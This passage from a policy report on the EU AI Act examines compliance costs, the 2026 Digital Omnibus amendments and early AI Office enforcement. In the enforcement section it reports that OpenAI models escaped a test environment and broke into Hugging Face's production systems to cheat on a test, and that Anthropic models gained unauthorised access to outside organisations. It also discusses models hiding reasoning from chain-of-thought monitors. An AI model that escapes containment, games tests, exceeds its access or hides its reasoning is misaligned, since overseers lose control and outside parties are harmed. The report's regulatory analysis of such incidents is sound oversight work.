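The 19% estimate is close to the widely cited 17% only by coincidence. It applies to a company that trains one of the world's more powerful models and has no staff checking whether the model is dangerous.

Salaries matter more than any other assumption. If the staff cost €600,000 each, the most expensive case for the smaller run rises from €9.3 million to €16.2 million. The example also leaves out new security equipment, and a developer with €1 billion to spend on one run would probably need more than 20 staff. But developers also pay for research, failed experiments and staff outside the training run, so compliance would take a smaller percentage of the whole development budget.

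Delay could easily cost more than all of this. Twenty business days of testing is four weeks, and a model that earns €1 billion a year takes in about €77 million in that time. The company gets most of that money later if customers wait, but not if they sign a contract with a competitor. This may help explain why providers worried so much that outside testing would become a system of approval before release.

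For a small provider in the lower tier, the main cost is documentation. The company with 20 employees trained its 7-billion-parameter model in about 73,000 chip-hours, which cost about €200,000 at an assumed €2.75 an hour. Renda and colleagues cite 150 hours as the time a manufacturer needs to prepare the technical file for a laptop. If the company needs 150 hours in total for the Model Documentation Form, the public summary and the copyright policy, and its engineers' time costs €80 an hour, the documents would cost €12,000, or 6% of the cost of the training run. At the official wage of €32 an hour, they would cost €4,800. Ten hours with an outside lawyer at €400 an hour would add €4,000.

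Those sums are tolerable for a company that can afford to train a model. Compliance should also cost less for the second model, because the company can keep its copyright policy and reuse much of the text. Engineering the safeguard against copying protected works would add to these sums.

### Why size matters

Filling in the Form takes about as long for a model that cost €200,000 as for one that cost €1 billion. An expense of €12,000 is 6% of the cheaper model's cost and about 0.001% of the more expensive one's. Large developers can also spread the cost of a lawyer or an audit over several models, while a start-up may have only one.

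Most small companies fall below the 10^25 threshold, so the expensive duties don't apply to them. If the 20-person company had to follow the Safety and Security chapter, even the lowest cost in the table would be four and a half times the cost of its training run. But few companies of that size can pay the tens of millions of euros that, according to the European Commission, it costs to reach the threshold.

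The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They cite an estimate that the computing power of an AI chip grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. If chip prices stayed the same, a €50 million run would cost about €11 million three years later. The €2.3 million in the middle row of the table would then be about 21% of the run's cost instead of 4.7%.

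The forecast counts models, and a large developer may release several in a year, so the number of affected companies will grow more slowly. It also includes models that may never be offered in Europe. Even so, a threshold that exempts small companies in 2026 could cover some of them in 2028. Yew and colleagues argue that high compliance costs encourage companies to arrange their products so that the law technically no longer covers them. For example, a developer might stop a training run just below 10^25 FLOP, which would cut its compliance costs without making the model noticeably safer.

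Companies could also share some of the fixed costs. Brundage suggests common systems for anonymous reports from staff and for bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Small developers wouldn't each need a separate hotline, and employees might trust one that their managers don't run.

There is little evidence that the Act has already held back small firms. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between German start-ups with high-risk products and those without. This is mildly reassuring, but the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so investors may not have taken them into account. The result also concerns products, not models. Among 111 start-ups working with generative AI, which often build on somebody else's model, only 12% had high-risk duties, so the €400,000 figure is irrelevant to most of the rest.

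Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) had the most trouble with overlapping EU laws, for instance where both the AI Act and the rules on medical devices apply. The white paper concludes that the Act itself is not the main obstacle. Interviewing companies is a reasonable way to find out what bothers them, but it can't show how many products a law prevented, because it leaves out founders who gave up on an idea before starting a company.

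### What the duties save

Documentation saves time for the companies that build on a model. Without it, each company has to ask the developer the same questions about what the model can do and how to integrate it. Suppose each company spends five hours finding out, and the developer spends two hours answering each one. With 20 companies, that takes 140 hours, about as long as the small provider in the example spends on all its documents. With 500 companies, it takes 3,500 hours, worth €280,000 at €80 an hour.

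The real saving is smaller because even good documents will not prevent every question. Most of the saving goes to customers, while the developer pays to write the documents, so a developer that looks only at its own accounts will see a burden even where the rule saves money overall. These hours are illustrative, and the study by Renda and colleagues has no estimate of the saving because it covers only costs. The Commission could measure the saving fairly cheaply by asking a sample of downstream providers how long they spent getting information about a model before and after its developer published the documents.

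The harm avoided is potentially much larger, and much harder to measure. A safety programme that costs €10 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a €1 billion disaster by one percentage point. For a €100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is enough. But companies cannot currently tell from test results whether their safeguards have reduced the risk by that much, by ten times as much or not at all. The calculation also puts a monetary value on deaths, which some people will reject.

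It does at least show why a company's own budget is a poor guide to how much testing is worthwhile. The developer pays the whole €10 million, but most of the damage from a biological attack or a failed power grid would fall on people who never bought its product. Testing could therefore be worth doing even if it loses the developer money.

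## The simplification of the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

When the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in November 2025, its officials had no reliable figures for what the Act cost companies. They admitted this in the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) and explained that most of the Act did not apply yet. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI ("omnibus" is the EU's name for a law that amends several others at once). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more but barely changed the duties on general-purpose models.

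### Where the pressure came from

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the report's argument that accumulating rules raise companies' costs and keep new competitors out of the market. Draghi wanted simpler EU law, with special consideration for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones. His argument fits the documentation duties better than the safety duties, which few small companies face.

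The Commission then set targets to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized companies, by the end of 2029, according to a statement quoted in Briefly's *The EU's Digital Omnibus offers relief for ad tech*. That means reducing recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion. Under such a target, officials get credit for removing paperwork, which they can count, but not for keeping a document that might help prevent an accident.

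On 3 July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause to both the model rules, due the next month, and the high-risk rules, due a year later. The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules only.

The American government objected to EU digital rules in general. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. It is hard to tell how much this pressure influenced the Omnibus. American companies develop most of the leading models, so a proposal written to satisfy Washington would presumably have relaxed the rules for models,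 which the Omnibus did not do.

### From proposal to regulation

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 without an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* objects that the wider digital package made substantive changes that nobody had properly assessed. This criticism is fair for the AI part, because postponing the longest set of rules in the Act is a policy choice, even if the reasons are practical.

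The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9. A dispute over AI in products that already have their own safety laws then delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The governments' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records.

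The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. (The European Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which does not match the Official Journal.)

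Parliament and the Council changed much of the proposal:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Regulation as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Rules apply six months after standards or other tools are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply 12 months after the tools are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
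| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies lose the duty; the Commission and governments encourage training | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Systems in high-risk areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk | No public registration | Registration, with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six more months | Four more months, until 2 December 2026 |
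| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No change | New ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Approval of codes of practice | Commission loses the power to make a code generally valid | The same |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to uses such as recruitment in August 2026 and to regulated products in August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months respectively.

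### What changed for models and codes

The main change to codes of practice is that the Commission can no longer give a code "general validity". Article 56(6), as first adopted (European Union, 2024), let it do so by approving the code through an implementing act, a binding decision it takes with a committee of national governments. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had warned that such approval could bind companies that never signed the code. Under the amended paragraph, the Commission assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment.

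This gives Meta and other non-signatories more certainty and does not change the work of companies that have signed. The EU loses a possible way to apply the Code's safety measures to developers that stay outside it, such as DeepSeek. The loss is modest because Articles 53 and 55 bind those developers anyway, and the Commission can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. National governments also lose some influence. Their AI Board used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office, but now it gives an opinion, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of it.

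The AI Office gained considerable powers over AI systems. It is now the only supervisor for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including AI in regulated products and systems provided by banks or the police.

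For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. That is almost €14 million a day for a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion.

These inspection powers cover systems, while the rules for models have separate enforcement provisions. But the EU regulation lets the Office use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act. If officials inspecting a chatbot found records of a failed biology test on the underlying model, they could apparently use those records in a case under Article 55. This may not happen often, since most leading developers test their models outside the EU.

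The change also helps with AI agents, which the Code's safety chapter covers poorly. One office can now examine both a model and the coding agent that its developer sells. National authorities still supervise agents built on another company's model, such as a travel company's booking agent.

Dealing with one supervisor instead of up to 27 should reduce paperwork for large developers, but it could also harm the supervision of models. Commission staff estimated that the Office would need 53 more people, mostly to oversee at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more on platforms. The regulation promises "adequate resources" but gives no number. Without the new staff, officials who should be reading Model Reports may have to supervise chatbots instead.

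One amendment adds to developers' work. Under Article 25, a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help it will give. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine, and the exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. A maker of recruitment software could use such an agreement to learn how the developer dealt with biased training data, which the Model Documentation Form reserves for the authorities. For recruitment software, the duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules.

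Model developers may now also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Developers may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice, and they must delete the data afterwards. The change removes a legal obstacle to testing for discrimination but does not require anyone to test, and the final Code no longer requires such testing for every model with systemic risk. Developers also may not give other parties access to the data, which may make the tests harder for outside evaluators to check.

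The new ban on sexual images made without consent applies to AI systems, but it will also affect some models. A provider breaks it by selling a system that can foreseeably produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the data and training the model to refuse, so a developer that offers its own image generator may have to retrain the model. This is a substantive burden from a law meant to simplify, but it seems justified because victims can do very little once the images have spread.

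### What stayed the same

The regulation does not amend Article 53 or Article 55, and it leaves the 10^25 threshold and the deadlines for models unchanged. The Commission confirmed at the end of July that it would start enforcing the model rules on schedule, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

The relief for small mid-caps also applies only to AI systems, not to the duties for models. It gives these companies a simpler technical file, a quality management system suited to their size, and a lower cap on certain fines. A small mid-cap that develops a model faces the same rules on fines as a large developer, and it still depends on the concessions in the Code for lighter safety paperwork.

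The rules for general-purpose AI models now apply long before the rules for many of the products built on them. The developer of a new language model has had to document it since August 2025, while a company that uses the model to rank job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. This order helps the company, which can get the developer's documents well before it has to write its own.

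### How the Commission calculated the savings

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the whole digital package, which covers data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks as well as the AI Act. Bonini (2025), in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act*, attributes this figure to the changes to the AI Act alone. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites the same figure to show the scale of the burden on small AI companies.

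For the AI part, Commission staff estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million a year:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| No AI literacy duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Supervision by the AI Office instead of national authorities | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
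| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

More than half of the total comes from the literacy duty, based on a guess of €1,000 per company. Companies in a Commission survey often reported higher costs, but nearly half of them had more than 750 employees, so officials chose a much lower average. Parliament and the Council then kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies will still spend some of this money.

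The saving from delaying the high-risk rules is the extra cost of complying before standards exist. The 34% comes from the same survey, in which 20% of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% by 50–80%, and about 27% by 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. One can reproduce the 34% by taking 80% for the first group, the midpoint of the range for the next two, and zero for those who gave no figure. Leaving them out raises the result to about 57%, and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages are also consistent with as few as 15 answers, which is very little evidence for a figure of this size. The table gives a yearly saving, but the saving would end when the delay does.

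The figure for small mid-caps seems to be wrong. The staff document starts with 38,000 such companies, of which 41% use AI. A third of those develop it, and a tenth of those developers have high-risk systems. That makes about 520 companies, not 1,250, and a saving of roughly €1 million. Officials appear to have left the 41% out of the calculation.

The Jacques Delors Centre calls the calculation for the digital package one-sided, and the registration requirement is an example. Registering would take a company about two and a half hours, and it lets the public see which companies have decided that the high-risk rules don't apply to their products. The estimate includes the €100 each company would save by not registering, but not the value of the register to the public. Parliament and the Council were right to keep the requirement.

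None of the estimated savings come from Articles 53 and 55, so the estimate is not evidence of what the model rules cost or how much companies would save if legislators relaxed them.

### Were the reasons for simplification good ones?

Companies had a good case for more time on the high-risk rules. The European standards bodies had missed their deadlines, and many governments had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight, and some have to pay for an outside assessment they could otherwise avoid. In one Commission consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timetable as their main difficulty.

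This reason is much weaker for models, because the Code was ready only just before the duties began. That probably best explains why legislators gave high-risk systems more time but did not change the model duties.

The Commission's proposal would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready early. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the latest dates the proposal allowed, which were also the dates requested by CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta. Companies now know when they must be ready, but the public will not benefit from the rules any sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, either the rules will apply without them or companies will ask for another delay.

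The regulation did less about overlapping laws than many companies wanted. It moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so the EU's machinery law will contain the AI requirements instead. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duplicated duties companies can skip. Skipping a duty is sensible if both laws require the same check, but manufacturers will have to wait to find out whether they do.

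Guidance may help small companies more than exemptions do, because a company that is unsure which rules apply to it cannot tell whether it needs an exemption. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized companies what they found difficult about the Act, 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied to them, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and only 8% named bureaucracy or duplicated procedures.

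### Were the critics right?

Consumer groups and other NGOs argued that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that did nothing in 2025 did end up spending less, and it may count on another delay in 2027. But the companies were not mainly responsible for the missing standards and authorities, so enforcing the rules on time would have punished them for other people's delays.

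Companies that had prepared early had a reasonable complaint about the timing. Until the Council voted on 29 June 2026, a careful company had to be ready for 2 August. Most of its preparation will still be useful because the requirements changed little, but its competitors got 16 more months before they had to pay for the same work.

Critics who feared weaker protection won several of their demands. The European data protection authorities and the consumer organisation BEUC had objected to dropping the registration requirement and companies' AI literacy duty, and the final text keeps both in a lighter form. The Council and Parliament also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary".

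The delay will weaken protection for longer than 16 months because high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before those dates exempts the whole product type. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the rules, although it must comply by August 2030 if public authorities use it. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption fairly soon, but a simple scoring tool that nobody updates could keep it indefinitely. General-purpose AI models have no such exemption, and even older ones must comply by August 2027.

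### What may change next

There seems to be no public proposal to amend Articles 53 and 55 or revise the Code. The Commission is conducting a wider review of EU digital law, the Digital Fitness Check, which covers the rules' combined effect on competitiveness. The review could lead to further amendments before 2029, when the Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act itself. Civil society groups have pressed in the other direction, urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement, according to Uuk.

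The Act lets the Commission update the 10^25 threshold and the lists of required documentation without a new law, through delegated acts that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. This process is faster than another omnibus and could make the rules lighter or stricter. For instance, if officials have never used some entries in the technical file, the Commission could remove them.

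By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The regulation requires it to request new standards "without undue delay", but only to help companies that must follow both the high-risk rules and other product laws.

For now, the European Commission is interpreting the Code instead of rewriting it. Its October 2026 report on responsibility for risk applies two principles of EU law that can conflict. Proportionality favours a reading that requires no more than necessary, while *effet utile* favours one that makes the rule effective. An interpretation can therefore add or remove work without changing the text. Companies get an answer sooner this way, but Parliament and the Council have no vote on it.

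The first new demands may be for disclosure of energy use. In October 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about its institutions, closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Since the Model Documentation Form already covers the electricity used in training, publishing the figure would add almost no work.

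## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect. During the cooperative first year, the AI Office could request information or access from companies but could not require them to provide it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the Office's choices in its first months of enforcement would shape whether providers treated the Code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

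### The new powers

The AI Office now has four formal tools:

| Tool | Article of the Act | What the Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, itself or through outside experts, with access through an interface or to the source code |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
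| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when a company's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Scientific Panel. This panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing.

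Officials can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation, even if its model turns out to be safe. These may be the easiest cases to win, because it is much simpler to prove that a company sent a false figure than that it misjudged the probability of a biological attack.

The European Commission still calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool, and plans to use its formal powers where they are not enough. An engineer can explain a test to an official in an hour-long call, while a formal answer may need a week of legal review. But researchers, competitors and other outsiders cannot see what the AI Office asked for in a dialogue or what it accepted, so they will not know if it settles for weak testing.

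### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office has also opened three channels for outside reports. Companies that build on a model can report its provider for problems such as poor documentation or weak cybersecurity. People who work with a provider can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but it covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. A photographer who thinks a developer ignored her opt-out therefore seems to have no formal way to complain about the model itself.

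The whistleblower tool matters most for the safety duties, because an employee may know that testers ran out of time or that managers changed a risk tier before a launch. The final Code dropped the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, but many of the relevant employees work in California and may find it hard to rely on that protection.

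### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

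There were two sets of questions. All of the more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions on safety:

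- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said some providers did not get these questions because the Office had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission had warned that it would send more requests to companies it knew less about, and it seems to have done so.

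If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

A signatory that has followed the Code should find the safety questions fairly easy to answer, because the Code already requires it to record most of the answers in its Framework and Model Reports. A company that has not signed has to assemble those answers from scratch. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have checked whether the rules cover them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way".

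If that account of the Office's view is accurate, the Office's test is more demanding than the statute. Articles 53 and 55 are shorter than the code's three chapters and do not mention, for instance, a public call for evaluators.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month before the requests, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to cheat on the test they were taking. They reached the internet through a flaw in third-party software that its maker did not know about. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity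 tests.

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission kept the briefing to itself. That would have been sensible until the flaw was fixed, but it would have left members of Parliament unable to judge whether the reporting duty had worked.

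Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but does not make it entirely clear how serious an incident has to be, so much depends on the company's own view.

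At little cost, the Office could settle when a report is due by publishing examples of cases that do and do not require one. It could also accept a one-page notice in doubtful cases. Writing the notice would take a company about an hour and cost much less than paying lawyers to argue that no report was due.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Several lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the July incidents at all, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports. The doubt comes from an exemption for testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that placed the Hugging Face break-in in a "murky area" for this reason. The relevant texts point in different directions:

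| Text | What it provides for the period before release |
|---|---|
| Article 2(8) of the Act | Exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions |
| The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model | Leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market |
| Article 52 | Requires notification within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold |
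| Article 55 | Requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development |
| Recital 115, in the Act's preamble | Expects a report when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident |
| The Code's Safety and Security chapter | Requires quick tests during development, protection of the parameters, and a halt to development if the risks are unacceptable |

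Such an incident may make the case for the exemption look weaker than it is. The wording is broad, and it appears both as an exemption and in the definition. There is also good reason for it, because researchers have to find out what a model can do before anyone decides to sell it, and regulating every laboratory experiment would discourage the tests that reveal danger.

On the other side, Article 55 would make little sense if the law did not cover what happens before launch, because providers must assess risks that stem from development. The recital on incidents also mentions development expressly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises Farrell's argument that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle, including its initial training. On this view, the AI Office had a legal basis for seeking some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU.

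The argument based on the exception for testing in "real-world conditions" is weaker. The models did attack real systems, but the Act defines this testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended its test to stay inside the laboratory.

According to Stan, one of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which may matter more than any of these texts. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU in July, an exemption for testing before release is of little help to it for that model. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a separate version without the usual safeguards, and a court would then have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

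The most workable reading is probably that the Act's rules don't apply to experiments while they are under way, but a provider that later puts the model on the market must have dealt with the risks created by its development. This reading gives both texts some effect, but it leaves a gap, because a company may never release a dangerous research model, or may release it only outside Europe. If that model escapes and breaks into a European hospital, the hospital's country can prosecute under its hacking laws, but the AI Office may have no right to a report.

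The Code partly fills this gap for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both signed the chapter and its duties apply throughout development. It requires them to isolate their models and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing it does not extend the Act, however, so the Office could ask questions based on the Code but could impose a fine only for a breach of the Act. A fine for conduct in July would also be open to objection, because the power to impose fines began in August. Poor containment that continued after 2 August would be easier to fine.

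Legislators could close the gap with a narrow duty to report any pre-release test that harms somebody outside the company. Laboratories could experiment as freely as before, and would have to report only the rare test that reached an outsider's computer.

### More questions in the autumn

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them requests for information. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, so they may be the August requests or a continuation of them.

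In November the Commission followed up with both companies. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

That last question concerns one of the main safeguards against a model that misbehaves. Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning to cheat or escape. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or writes something that does not reflect what it is doing, developers will find it harder to catch an incident like the one in July before the model reaches another company's servers.

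The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office in a Model Report if their research has made the chain of thought harder to follow, so they should have disclosed this without being asked. The Commission may have asked because the reporting failed, either because the reports omitted this information or because they were vague. It may also have asked even though the reporting was adequate, because it wanted the companies to answer in a form that exposes them to a fine for misleading information.

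### Thirty-six people

Most of what the AI Office knows about these models comes from the companies, which declare how much computing power they used, how the model performed in tests, how well they protect it and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Stan counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and Uuk, summarising a New York Times report, gives a figure of about 40 for the safety unit. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 staff.

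More than 30 models are above the threshold, so the unit has roughly one person per model. If the forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 is right and the unit does not grow, there will be between three and nine models per person.

Full evaluations take far more than that. In the earlier cost example, outside testing of one model took 20 specialists 20 working days each, or 400 days of work. Thirty-six people working 220 days a year have 7,920 days, enough for about 20 such evaluations if they did nothing else, or about five if they spent a quarter of their time on testing. Outside experts can add to this, but they cost money, and the companies are trying to hire the same scarce people.

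In 2022, Axel Voss warned that the Act's costs could consume 40% of a small firm's profits. He now complains that its enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. The two complaints are consistent, because a company can spend heavily on documents that nobody has time to check.

### Checking what companies declare

A small unit can still make false statements risky if companies do not know which claims it will check. If it evaluated five of 30 models a year, chosen at random, each model would have a one-in-six chance of being evaluated. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. Even if the fine were only a tenth of that, the expected cost would be €5 million, more than twice the €2.3 million cost of extra staff, an audit and outside evaluation in the earlier example. This assumes that an evaluation would expose the false claim, which is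 far from certain if the behaviour being tested is rare.

Declared computing power is easier to check than some other declarations because officials can compare it with electricity use. With the chips from the example of the 20-person company, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and 6.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A company that declares a run just below the threshold but reports 20 gigawatt-hours either has very inefficient chips or needs to explain the discrepancy. The energy entry in the Model Documentation Form has little safety value by itself, but it is useful for this comparison. Both figures come from the company, so officials would sometimes also need an invoice from the cloud provider or electricity supplier.

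Test results are harder to check. The Office can rerun an automated benchmark in a day or two if it has access to the model, and a large difference from the declared score would justify a closer look. But it cannot easily repeat a three-week laboratory study with volunteers, so it has to rely on outside evaluators for those studies. This is another reason to be strict about the exemptions that let a company do without outside evaluators.

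Security is probably the hardest duty to verify from Brussels. A company can send the AI Office its policy on staff access to model parameters, but officials can't tell from the policy whether an engineer has copied the parameters to a laptop. The Office's new powers to enter premises apply to its supervision of AI systems rather than models, and most of the relevant sites are outside the EU anyway. An independent audit would help, and some American states are beginning to require one.

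### When short reports cost more, and when long ones do

A shorter report saves the company time but may not save the regulator any. Suppose a Model Report rates a model's biological risk as "moderate" and gives the test score without explaining how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The tester could have written the missing half page in an hour. If the regulator requests it later, an official has to draft a request stating its legal basis, purpose and deadline, the tester has to remember the details of testing done in May, and the company's lawyers have to review the answer. If the answer is incomplete, they all have to repeat the process.

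The questions about the summer's incidents followed this pattern, from voluntary documents to formal requests to further questions in November. Some repetition was unavoidable because the companies were still finding out what had happened. But a developer could have explained beforehand how it isolates its models during tests.

Longer reports fail in another way, by taking officials too long to read. Suppose that 15 companies each send the Office three Model Reports or updates a year, each covering ten evaluations. With the minimum of five samples per evaluation, officials would have 2,250 samples to read, which would take about 190 hours at five minutes each. With 300 samples per evaluation, enough for a good chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the reading would take 11,250 hours, or about seven people working full-time for a year. Records of agents, which can run to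 hundreds of steps, would take much longer.

Companies can therefore send the extra samples with little effort, but officials need a lot of time to read them. The samples are still useful if officials search them with software and read only what it flags, or if they open the files only for models that worry them. A few hundred extra pages of prose are less worthwhile, since officials may have to read most of them to find the one sentence that matters. Length is also no longer evidence of effort, because companies can now produce such pages in minutes with their own models.

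The Office first needs a few pages that list, in a fixed order for each risk, the result closest to the company's limit, the safety margin, who ran the test and for how long, and what went wrong. The details can follow in an appendix. This would shorten the reading without removing any evidence, and an official could compare two companies in an afternoon.

### How general wording becomes a checklist

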